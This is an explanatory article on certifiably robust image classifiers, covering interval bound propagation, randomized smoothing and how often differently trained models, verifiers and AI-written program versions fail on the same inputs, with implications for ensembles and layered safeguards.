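# Correlated errors in certifiably robust models, and what they mean for ensembles and defence in depth

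## What a robustness certificate guarantees, and what counts as a mistake

A certifiably robust model is a classifier, nearly always a neural network, that comes with a way of proving that small changes to a given input cannot change its answer. Researchers build such models because ordinary image classifiers, though accurate on normal pictures, can go wrong after changes too slight for a person to notice. Even the best certified models leave many inputs without a proof. Using more than one model can help if they miss different inputs, so we need to know how likely a second model is to catch an input that the first one misses. A certified model can miss an input in several ways, and that likelihood depends on which of them we count.

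### Small changes and three ways to train against them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model answer wrongly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the usual case, in which the altered picture looks just like the original to a person but the network misclassifies it.

The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change under consideration, as measured by a chosen distance. Most work on certified training uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any pixel value. A radius of 2/255 then lets every pixel value in the image change at once by up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its radii are not comparable with ℓ∞ radii. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel value, or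 of 8 steps in each of a thousand pixel values.

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, on clean inputs. Adversarial training attacks the network during training and trains it on the altered inputs. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the radius, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the point back whenever it leaves the radius. Networks trained this way are much harder to fool, but they carry no guarantee, because an attack can miss an input that would fool the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example from the MNIST set of handwritten digits. They ran 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starting points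 against a small network, which still classified an image of an "eight" correctly. An exhaustive search within the same radius found an altered version that the network classified as a "two". Attacks therefore give only a lower bound on a model's true error, and De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, warn that this bound may be well below the true error.

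Certified training reduces an upper bound on the network's loss over every input within the radius, rather than the loss on the worst input an attack finds.

### Proof by intervals

A verifier is an algorithm that tries to produce a certificate. It has to show that the network scores the same class highest at every point within the radius. Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, and the best exact verifiers take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Practical verifiers therefore start with bounds that may be loose but are never wrong.

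Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way of getting such bounds. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, work through a network small enough to check by hand:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The ReLU function returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ can each lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. Their sum lies in [−2, 2], so the ReLU's output lies in [0, 2], and so does y. This calculation shows that y ≥ 0 for every permitted pair of inputs, which covers infinitely many possible attacks. If y were the correct class's score minus the score of its only rival, no permitted input could give the rival the higher score.

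For a real network, the verifier repeats the same steps many times. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its half-width r. A layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the half-width to |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. For a ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, the verifier only has to apply the function to the two ends of the interval. At the last layer, it certifies the input if the lowest possible score of the true class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The whole check takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

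Intervals are fast to compute, but the bounds can be loose because they don't track how quantities depend on each other. For example, if a network computes ReLU(x₁) twice and subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always zero. But with x₁ in [−1, 1], each copy has the interval [0, 1], so the difference gets the interval [−1, 1]. In a deep network trained in the standard way, this looseness builds up from layer to layer until the final bounds are useless. Much of it comes from "unstable" ReLUs, whose input interval straddles zero, so the verifier cannot determine whether they are on or off.

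Gowal and colleagues found that training can give a network tight interval bounds, even though interval bound propagation (IBP) gives weak bounds on networks in general. Their training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at the worst scores the intervals allow, and they raise ε slowly from zero during training. Later methods relax this training. SABR propagates intervals only from a small box around a point that an attack has found, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack-based loss and the interval-based loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods.

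When quick bounds are inconclusive, a complete verifier can split the problem into cases. It bounds the network again with an unstable ReLU assumed on, then with it assumed off, and repeats this for the other unstable ReLUs. This procedure, called branch and bound, always ends in a proof or a counterexample if given unlimited time. With a time limit, it may stop before finding either.

### Proof by noise

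Randomized smoothing gets its certificates without looking inside the network at all. Start with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns, for an input x, the class that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel of x. Let p_A be the probability that f gives this most common class. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p_A is above one half, the answer of g cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

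R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and the certified radius about 0.64. With p_A = 0.99 the radius grows to about 1.16, and as p_A falls towards one half it shrinks to nothing. (The formula treats all the remaining probability as if it belonged to a single rival class. A somewhat larger radius is available to anyone who can bound the runner-up separately.)

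The proof considers every classifier f that gives class A with probability p_A around x. Cohen and colleagues show that when an attacker shifts x by a perturbation δ, the probability of A falls most for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ, and it stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For any other such f, including the actual network, the probability of A is at least as high.

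Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it by sampling. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the leading class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If that bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. A smoothing certificate is therefore statistical, with up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) put the largest radius that can be certified with this many samples at about 3.8σ, even if f gives the same class every time.

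Randomised smoothing works with a base network of any size. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes that no other certified defence could then handle. Their classifier for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gave correct, certified answers on 49% of test images, and the best figure for a radius of 3.0 was 12%. Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to classify, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44% between the two settings.

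### Three accuracies and three kinds of failure

Three figures describe how a robust model performs on a test set. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacks the experimenters tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Each figure can be no higher than the one before it, because every input it counts is also counted in the earlier figures.

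A certified failure is an input for which the model has no certificate of the correct answer. That can come about in three ways:

- The model misclassifies the clean input, and there is no correct answer to certify.
- The model classifies the clean input correctly, but an attack within the radius changes its answer.
- No attack succeeds, but the verifier cannot finish the proof. Such an input is undecided.

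The size of each group is the difference between one accuracy and the next. The figures below come from Mao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. All the networks have the same architecture.

| Training method | Radius (ℓ∞) | Misclassified | Attack succeeds | Undecided | All certified failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
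| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 11.3% | 16.3% | about 72% | about 100% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 32.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 44.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 22.1% | 12.3% | 2.0% | 36.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.3% | 35.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 45.7% | 18.3% | 0.6% | 64.6% |

Most certified failures of the certified models are plain misclassifications. They make up about three-fifths of the total for MTL-IBP at the smaller radius and about three-quarters for IBP. This is partly because certified training lowers natural accuracy. The same architecture reaches 91.3% with standard training but only 78.8% with MTL-IBP.

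The adversarially trained network resists attack on more images than any of the certified models, but it has almost no certificates. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each and got no proofs, so the "about 72%" is an extrapolation from a very small sample. Some of those images may be safe, and others may have an adversarial perturbation within the radius that no attack has found yet.

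The number of undecided inputs depends on the verifier as well as the model. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retrained SABR with its published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked it with a fast, incomplete verifier. This gave a certified accuracy of 46.3%, whereas SABR's developers had reported 62.8% with a complete verifier. Since 64.1% of the answers withstood attack, the fast verifier alone would leave nearly 18% of the test set undecided. Experimenters commonly count undecided inputs as errors. Gowal and colleagues did so whenever their solvers ran out of time, and noted that the resulting error rate may be too high.

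Two models may both lack a certificate for an image because both misclassify it, in which case the second model adds nothing. But the same verifier may instead have run out of time on both, which is much weaker evidence that the models are alike. A count of inputs without certificates doesn't distinguish these cases, so it can't show by itself whether two models fail together.

Better tuning has not made certified failures rare. Kaulen and colleagues searched the training settings of the main methods and found several that improved on the published results, mainly in natural accuracy. Their best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only about 64.5% at 2/255 and 35.4% at 8/255. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is customary in the field. Tuning on separate images gave worse results.

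### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate holds for one input, one radius and one measure of distance. It guarantees nothing beyond that radius, and Cohen and colleagues show that if a smoothed classifier's base is linear, some perturbation just outside it always changes the prediction. The guarantee also does not cover other kinds of change, such as brightening a whole image, which does not mislead a human viewer but changes every pixel by a large amount. When Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST models on digits with altered brightness, neither certified nor adversarial training improved on standard training.

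A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a wrong answer can be stable too, so the certificate is no evidence that the answer is right. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same class for every input. No perturbation can change its answer, so with enough samples it can be certified at any radius, even though it is wrong on every input from every other class. In their example with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 50 noise samples per input, the constant classifier has an average certified radius of 0.565, counting the radius as zero for wrong answers. A classifier that gets every input right on 90% of its noisy copies has an average of only 0.544. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because the experimenters know the true labels of the test images. A user with a new image has only the certificate, which can be valid even when the image is misclassified.

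### Why several models look attractive

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one answer, for instance by majority vote or by averaging their scores. Ensembles are appealing because, if the models fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Two such models that each certify 90% of inputs would both certify 81% of inputs, and neither would certify only 1%. The failure rates in the table are much higher, but they would also shrink quickly. At 2/255, MTL-IBP lacks a certificate of the correct answer on 35.6% of the images. Two models failing independently at that rate would both fail on 12.7%, and three would all fail on 4.5%. However, a certificate from at least one model does not by itself certify the combined answer, which takes further argument.

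Defence in depth applies the same reasoning to whole systems, by placing several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describe the layers around general-purpose AI as training that limits harmful behaviour, filters at deployment, monitoring afterwards, and society's ability to absorb harm. These safeguards do not carry certificates of the kind described above, and attackers still get past them at a high rate, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which calls defence in depth a core principle of risk management. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of adding safeguards depends on whether their failures are correlated. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail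 together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, no better than a single safeguard. To reduce shared failures, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, recommends layers that draw on partly independent observations and models, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component does not defeat them all.

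## The theory of coinciding failures

The failures of real models usually fall somewhere between full independence and perfect correlation. To find out where, we compare how often the models fail together with how often they would if their failures were independent. The method is the same for misclassifications, successful attacks and certified failures, as long as each model has a yes-or-no result for each of the same inputs. Much of the theory comes from work in the 1980s on N-version programming, in which software engineers hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs.

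### How far two models fail together

Suppose that one model fails on a share p₁ of inputs and another on a share p₂. The share on which both fail is

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term, p₁p₂, is the independence baseline, the rate of shared failures expected by chance. The second term is the departure from that baseline. The error correlation φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two models' failure records, which mark each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The identity rearranges the definition of φ. If φ is zero, the models share failures at the baseline rate. If φ is 1, they fail on exactly the same inputs, and if it is negative, they share fewer failures than expected by chance.

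A count of shared failures means little without the baseline. Two models that fail independently on 60% of inputs each will both fail on about 36%. Two models that each fail on 1% of inputs and share half of those failures will both fail on only 0.5%, but that is fifty times the baseline of 0.01%.

Researchers who compare image classifiers with each other or with people often use Cohen's κ instead, under the name "error consistency". It starts from agreement, the share of inputs on which both models succeed or both fail:

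κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracies would reach. When the two models fail equally often, κ and φ are equal. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret this value as the share of outcomes the second model would copy from the first if it otherwise succeeded or failed at random, at its usual rate.

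Neither φ nor κ can reach 1 when the two models' accuracies differ. Suppose one model fails on 10% of inputs and the other on 40%. Even if the weaker model fails on every input where the better one fails, φ is only 0.41 and κ only 0.29. In general, if p₁ is the smaller failure rate and p₂ the larger, φ cannot exceed √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))). A low φ between a strong model and a weak one is therefore poor evidence that they fail on different inputs. Small test sets also make the estimates noisy. When Klein and colleagues simulated pairs with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs.

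### Why separately built models still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by people who never spoke to each other do not necessarily fail independently. They imagined a population of programmers writing to the same specification and defined θ(x) as the share of the resulting programs that fail on input x. For neural networks, θ(x) would be the share of training runs that produce a model that fails on x.

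Pick two programs from this population at random. On a given input, the first fails with probability θ and so does the second, whatever the first one did, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate, so E[θ]² is the independence baseline. The excess is the variance of θ, which cannot be negative and is zero only if every input that comes up in use is equally difficult. The programs fail independently on any given input, but a failure of the first is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a failure of the second more likely.

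Suppose that 5% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.9, and the other 95% are easy, with θ = 0.02. Each model fails on 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4% of inputs. Two models fail together on 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.0004, or about 4.1%, compared with 0.4% if their failures were independent. The error correlation is Var(θ)/(E[θ](1 − E[θ])), which is 0.61. If the first model fails on an input, the second has a 64% chance of failing too, even though no part of either model was copied from the other.

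Inputs much less difficult than these can still spoil a reliability estimate. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, in which no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty, it would take seventeen programs.

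The result is an average over all pairs of programs that could be drawn, so a particular pair can do better. Two programs may, by chance, fail on entirely separate inputs.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

The two programs in this model come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the excess over the baseline becomes a covariance:

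P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that a program made by method A has a 10% chance of failing on each input in one half of the inputs and a 2% chance on each input in the other half, and that method B has these rates reversed. Each method then has an overall failure rate of 6%, so two programs that failed independently would fail together on 0.36% of inputs. Two programs made by method A fail together on 0.52%, but one program from each method fail together on only 0.20%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, therefore treat negative dependence as a better goal than independence.

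Choosing two nominally different methods doesn't guarantee negative covariance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to AI models that write code and others that check it. The covariance cannot be negative if whatever makes an input harder for one model also makes it harder for the other. Mixing methods still does no harm on average. If θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that models built with methods A and B fail on a given input, (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* likewise describes the Eckhardt–Lee result as the worst case.

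There is some evidence that image classifiers' errors are less correlated when the classifiers use different methods. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10 and compared their errors. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of random forests and other model types. The models were deliberately not tuned for accuracy, each learned from only 2,000 images, and the study measured correlation with φ_K rather than φ. The result therefore shows a pattern, not a value that can be applied to certified models.

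### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities, 3,000 miles apart, the same specification for a small anti-missile program. It had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program.

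The 27 accepted programs then ran on a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared all 241 yes-or-no results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independence would have given about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university do not fully explain them.

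Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had not shown the same problem. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' experiments had counted identical faults and had published no test of whether failures coincided, which is what matters for voting. They also cited a NASA-led experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs developed by a process much closer to the one the critics favoured. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

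Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on this point. Neither side's data settled the separate question of whether a better process would reduce correlation. Cai, Lyu (who had been one of the critics) and Vouk still described fault correlation as a matter of debate when they compared a later project with the NASA one in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

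Voting reduced failures in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that it was useless. According to figures in their reply, their programs failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and groups of three failed on 4 in 100,000. The experiment discredited the practice of calculating a system's reliability by multiplying failure rates, as if the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

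Separate development also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues recount that Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted the contact between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. They also report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, though the aircraft's certification did not depend on it.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

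AI has made extra versions of a program easy to write. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, using 23 language models in five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 of those 48 versions never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

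Changing the language or the tool often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a single geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions computed the circle passing through all three. When the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter and is smaller than the circle through all three corners.

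Voting still helped on average. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures at all. But the typical single version had none either, and much of the drop came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. The worst trios failed on 419 inputs. If two of the three members have the circle mistake, the third cannot outvote them.

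Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report a broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve models, five languages and 224 programming problems. They compared the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have given. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of that ideal gain, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. In absolute terms, voting among five raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. This fits the Littlewood–Miller account, in which adding a developer that makes different mistakes helps much more than rewording the request to the same developer.

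### What correlation does to a vote

Take n models with the same failure rate p, and let ρ be the average φ over all pairs. The share of models that fail varies from one input to the next, and the variance of that share is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

For independent models, the second factor is 1/n, so it shrinks towards zero as models are added. For correlated models, it shrinks only towards ρ. At ρ = 0.61, five models reduce it to 0.69, about the same as 1.5 independent models would, and adding more models can never reduce it further than 1.6 independent models would.

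Lower variance is useful only if the members are usually right. Count a majority vote of three as failing when at least two members fail. If each member fails on 30% of inputs, the vote fails on 21.6% when failures are independent and on 30% when they are perfectly correlated, so correlation has cancelled the benefit. If each member fails on 60%, the vote fails on 64.8% with independence and only 60% with perfect correlation. Independent voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common, and here that outcome is failure. (This count is pessimistic when there are many classes, because wrong votes may be split between several answers.)

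Eckhardt and Lee show that voting lowers the failure rate on inputs where θ is below one half and raises it where θ is above one half. A low average failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee that voting will help. If θ is 0.6 on a tenth of inputs and zero on the rest, a single model fails on 6% of inputs but a vote of three fails on 6.5%.

The earlier example, with 5% hard inputs, shows how much depends on the way the outputs are combined:

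| What counts as a failure | If failures were independent | With 5% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Both of two fail | 0.4% | 4.1% |
| All of three fail | 0.03% | 3.6% |
| At least two of three fail | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Adding more voters does not bring the last figure meaningfully below 5%, because nearly every vote on a hard input is wrong. A system that needs only one of its models to succeed does better, but it must identify which one did. A certificate only partly helps with this, because it shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct.

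### Shared difficulty and shared defects

Models can fail together for two reasons. The input may be hard, such as a blurred photograph that many unrelated models would get wrong, or the models may share a defect, such as mislabelled training images or a loose verifier. Replacing the faulty part can remove a shared defect, but hard inputs require a method that handles them better.

A count of shared failures can't distinguish between the two. In the example above, two models each failed on 6.4% of inputs and both failed on 4.1%, purely because some inputs were harder than others. Suppose instead that all inputs are equally hard, but the second model copies 61% of its outcomes from the first, as in Klein and colleagues' interpretation of κ. Each model again fails on 6.4% of inputs and both fail on 4.1%, so every count from the two records is the same in both cases, as are φ and κ.

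How often programs fail together also does not track how many faults they share. In the 1986 experiment, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also found many programs failing together because of faults that looked unrelated and sometimes sat in quite different parts of the code. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines why this happened.

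The failure records of two models are not enough to show whether they fail together because the inputs are difficult or because they share a defect. If models without the suspected defect fail on the same inputs too, difficulty is the likelier explanation. It also helps to compare models only on inputs of similar difficulty. Nogueira and colleagues partly did this by analysing ordinary tests separately from edge cases. They also read the faulty code and found that different failure patterns often had the same root cause. The same confusion can arise with safeguards around language models, if some requests are hard for every filter to judge. For certified models, changing the verifier is a direct check. If two models lack certificates for the same image and a stronger verifier then proves both answers correct, the weakness was in the first verifier. If both models misclassify the clean image,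 no verifier can help, and the cause must lie in the image or in what the two models learned.

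## How often certified models fail on the same inputs

Mao and colleagues' CTBENCH provides the most direct evidence on shared certified failures. They retrained the leading certified training methods under the same conditions and compared IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with three related methods. CROWN-IBP uses tighter linear bounds instead of intervals for the network's final outputs. TAPS applies intervals to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, so the intervals' overestimate partly cancels the attack's underestimate. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

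### Six training methods on 10,000 images

Mao and colleagues trained one network with each method at each of two perturbation radii on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. All the networks had the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, CNN7. The MNIST radii, 0.1 and 0.3, are fractions of the full brightness range, so a radius of 0.3 lets every pixel change by up to 76 of the 255 steps. For each network, the verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds per image trying to certify the 10,000 test images, using fast methods first and then a branch-and-bound program called MN-BaB.

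The table shows how many images were certified by none of the six networks, by one, and so on. The figures in brackets are the independence baselines, which Mao and colleagues calculated for six models with equal certified accuracy.

| Networks that certify the image | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 (0) | 452 (0) | 2,350 (35) | 5,206 (766) |
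| 1 | 25 (0) | 73 (0) | 653 (330) | 679 (2,457) |
| 2 | 21 (0) | 53 (2) | 520 (1,296) | 487 (3,283) |
| 3 | 30 (1) | 51 (39) | 564 (2,704) | 388 (2,339) |
| 4 | 32 (37) | 80 (445) | 708 (3,163) | 387 (937) |
| 5 | 56 (900) | 111 (2,698) | 894 (1,965) | 585 (200) |
| All 6 | 9,743 (9,062) | 9,180 (6,816) | 4,311 (507) | 2,268 (18) |

If the six networks had failed independently, 95% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 would have been certified by some networks but not all. The actual share was 33%. For the remaining images, either all six networks certified the image or none did, and both outcomes were much more common than the baseline in the table. The baseline assumes that the networks are equally accurate, but this makes little difference here. Using each network's own failure rate lowers the expected number of images that no network certifies only from 35 to 34.

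On MNIST at 0.3, each network fails on about 6% of images, so six independent networks would all fail on about one image in 18 million. The six networks all failed on 452 images out of 10,000. The ratio of observed to expected failures is this large mostly because failures are rare on MNIST, so the error correlation φ is a better measure of how alike the networks are. The table contains enough information to estimate it. If k networks fail on an image, it is a shared failure for k(k − 1)/2 of the 15 possible pairs. Adding these up over all images and dividing by 15 gives an average of 537 shared failures per pair, compared with 38 if the networks were independent. φ is therefore about 0.86, and when one network fails on an image, another has an 87% chance of failing too.

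The same calculation gives a φ of about 0.77 for MNIST at 0.1, 0.68 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.75 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The value for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the lowest partly because the networks differ in accuracy. Their failure rates range from 36% to 44%, so φ for the most unequal pair could not exceed 0.84 even if their failures overlapped as much as possible.

The MNIST images seem to vary in difficulty by degrees, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, rather than dividing neatly into impossible and easy ones. Every network failed on 452 of them, and each network failed on an average of 1.7% of the rest. If those remaining failures were independent, two or more networks would fail together on about 42 images, but they did so on 257.

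However, the networks differ in which images they certify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 7,650 images were certified by at least one network, while the best single network certified 6,441. How much of that difference an ensemble could capture depends on how it combines the networks' answers.

### A shallower network

Mao and colleagues also trained a five-layer network, CNN5, with three of the methods on MNIST at 0.3, and compared its certified failures with those of CNN7.

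| Training method | CNN5 fails | CNN7 fails | Both fail | Independence baseline | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 771 | 620 | 526 | 48 | 0.74 |
| SABR | 793 | 632 | 541 | 50 | 0.75 |
| MTL-IBP | 746 | 610 | 516 | 46 | 0.75 |

The values of φ follow from the formula for two models. For IBP, the failure rates are 0.0771 and 0.0620, and both networks fail on 0.0526 of the images:

φ = (0.0526 − 0.0771 × 0.0620) / √(0.0771 × 0.9229 × 0.0620 × 0.9380) ≈ 0.74

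φ could not exceed 0.89 here because CNN5 fails more often than CNN7. It would reach 0.89 if CNN5 failed on all 620 images on which CNN7 fails. CNN5 fails on 85% of them and certifies the other 94, although it is weaker overall.

Changing the network's depth therefore left most of the shared failures in place, and so did changing the smaller network's training method. All three CNN5 networks failed on 593 images, when 5 would be expected. But CNN5 and CNN7 are both convolutional networks built from the same kinds of layer. Li and colleagues found weakly correlated errors between convolutional networks and random forests, which differ from each other far more.

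### Misclassified, attacked or undecided

Mao and colleagues did not record which kinds of certified failure the networks shared, and one network can misclassify an image that is undecided for another. But the accuracies they report for each network limit how many of the shared failures can be of each kind.

Any image that all six networks misclassify must be among the errors of the network with the highest natural accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, that accuracy is 98.74%, so all six can misclassify at most 126 of the same images. Likewise, the number of images undecided for all six can't exceed the smallest number undecided for any one network. The share of undecided images ranges from 0.39% for CROWN-IBP to 0.78% for SABR, so at most 39 images can be undecided for all six.

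| Setting | No network certifies | Most that all six could misclassify | Most that could be undecided for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 82 | 1 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 126 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 2,118 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 4,572 | 18 |

Weak verification therefore explains few of the shared failures in any of the four settings. For IBP on MNIST at 0.1, the verifier left only one test image undecided, so the other shared failures must be images that the IBP network misclassifies or on which an attack succeeds.

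For MNIST at 0.3, the limits also show that successful attacks account for more than half of the shared failures for every network. MTL-IBP misclassifies 126 clean images, and another 65 are undecided. Even if all of these were among the 452 shared failures, 261 would remain that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes its answer. The same calculation gives at least 237 for each of the other five networks. The successfully attacked images may differ between networks, and a perturbation that fools one network may not fool another.

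The CIFAR-10 figures don't show how many of the shared failures are images that all six networks misclassify even when unaltered. The share could be as high as 90% at 2/255 and 88% at 8/255. However, a CNN7 network can learn to classify many of the shared failures at 2/255 correctly when they are unaltered. With standard training, it misclassifies only 873 of the CIFAR-10 test images, so it must be right on at least 1,477 of the 2,350 that none of the six networks could certify.

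### Two verifiers, one network

Mao and colleagues also compared two verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, both verifiers certified 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and only one certified the remaining 15. At 8/255, the figures were 3,537, 6,454 and 9. The certified totals match those of the MTL-IBP networks and none of the other five. If the verifiers had failed independently, they would have disagreed on more than 4,500 images at each radius.

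This is evidence about verifiers, though Mao and colleagues count it as further evidence that certified models share mistakes. No correct verifier can certify the right answer for an image if the network misclassifies it or an attack changes the network's answer. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network has 3,231 such images. Both verifiers had to fail on all of them, so their agreement on those images was guaranteed.

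The verifiers could have disagreed only on the 6,769 images where the network's answer withstood attack. Both failed on 318 of these, compared with about 16 expected if their failures were independent, so their failures are strongly correlated. Mao and colleagues expected this because both verifiers use branch and bound. Some of the 318 images may also have a successful attack that nobody has found, in which case the verifiers were right not to certify them.

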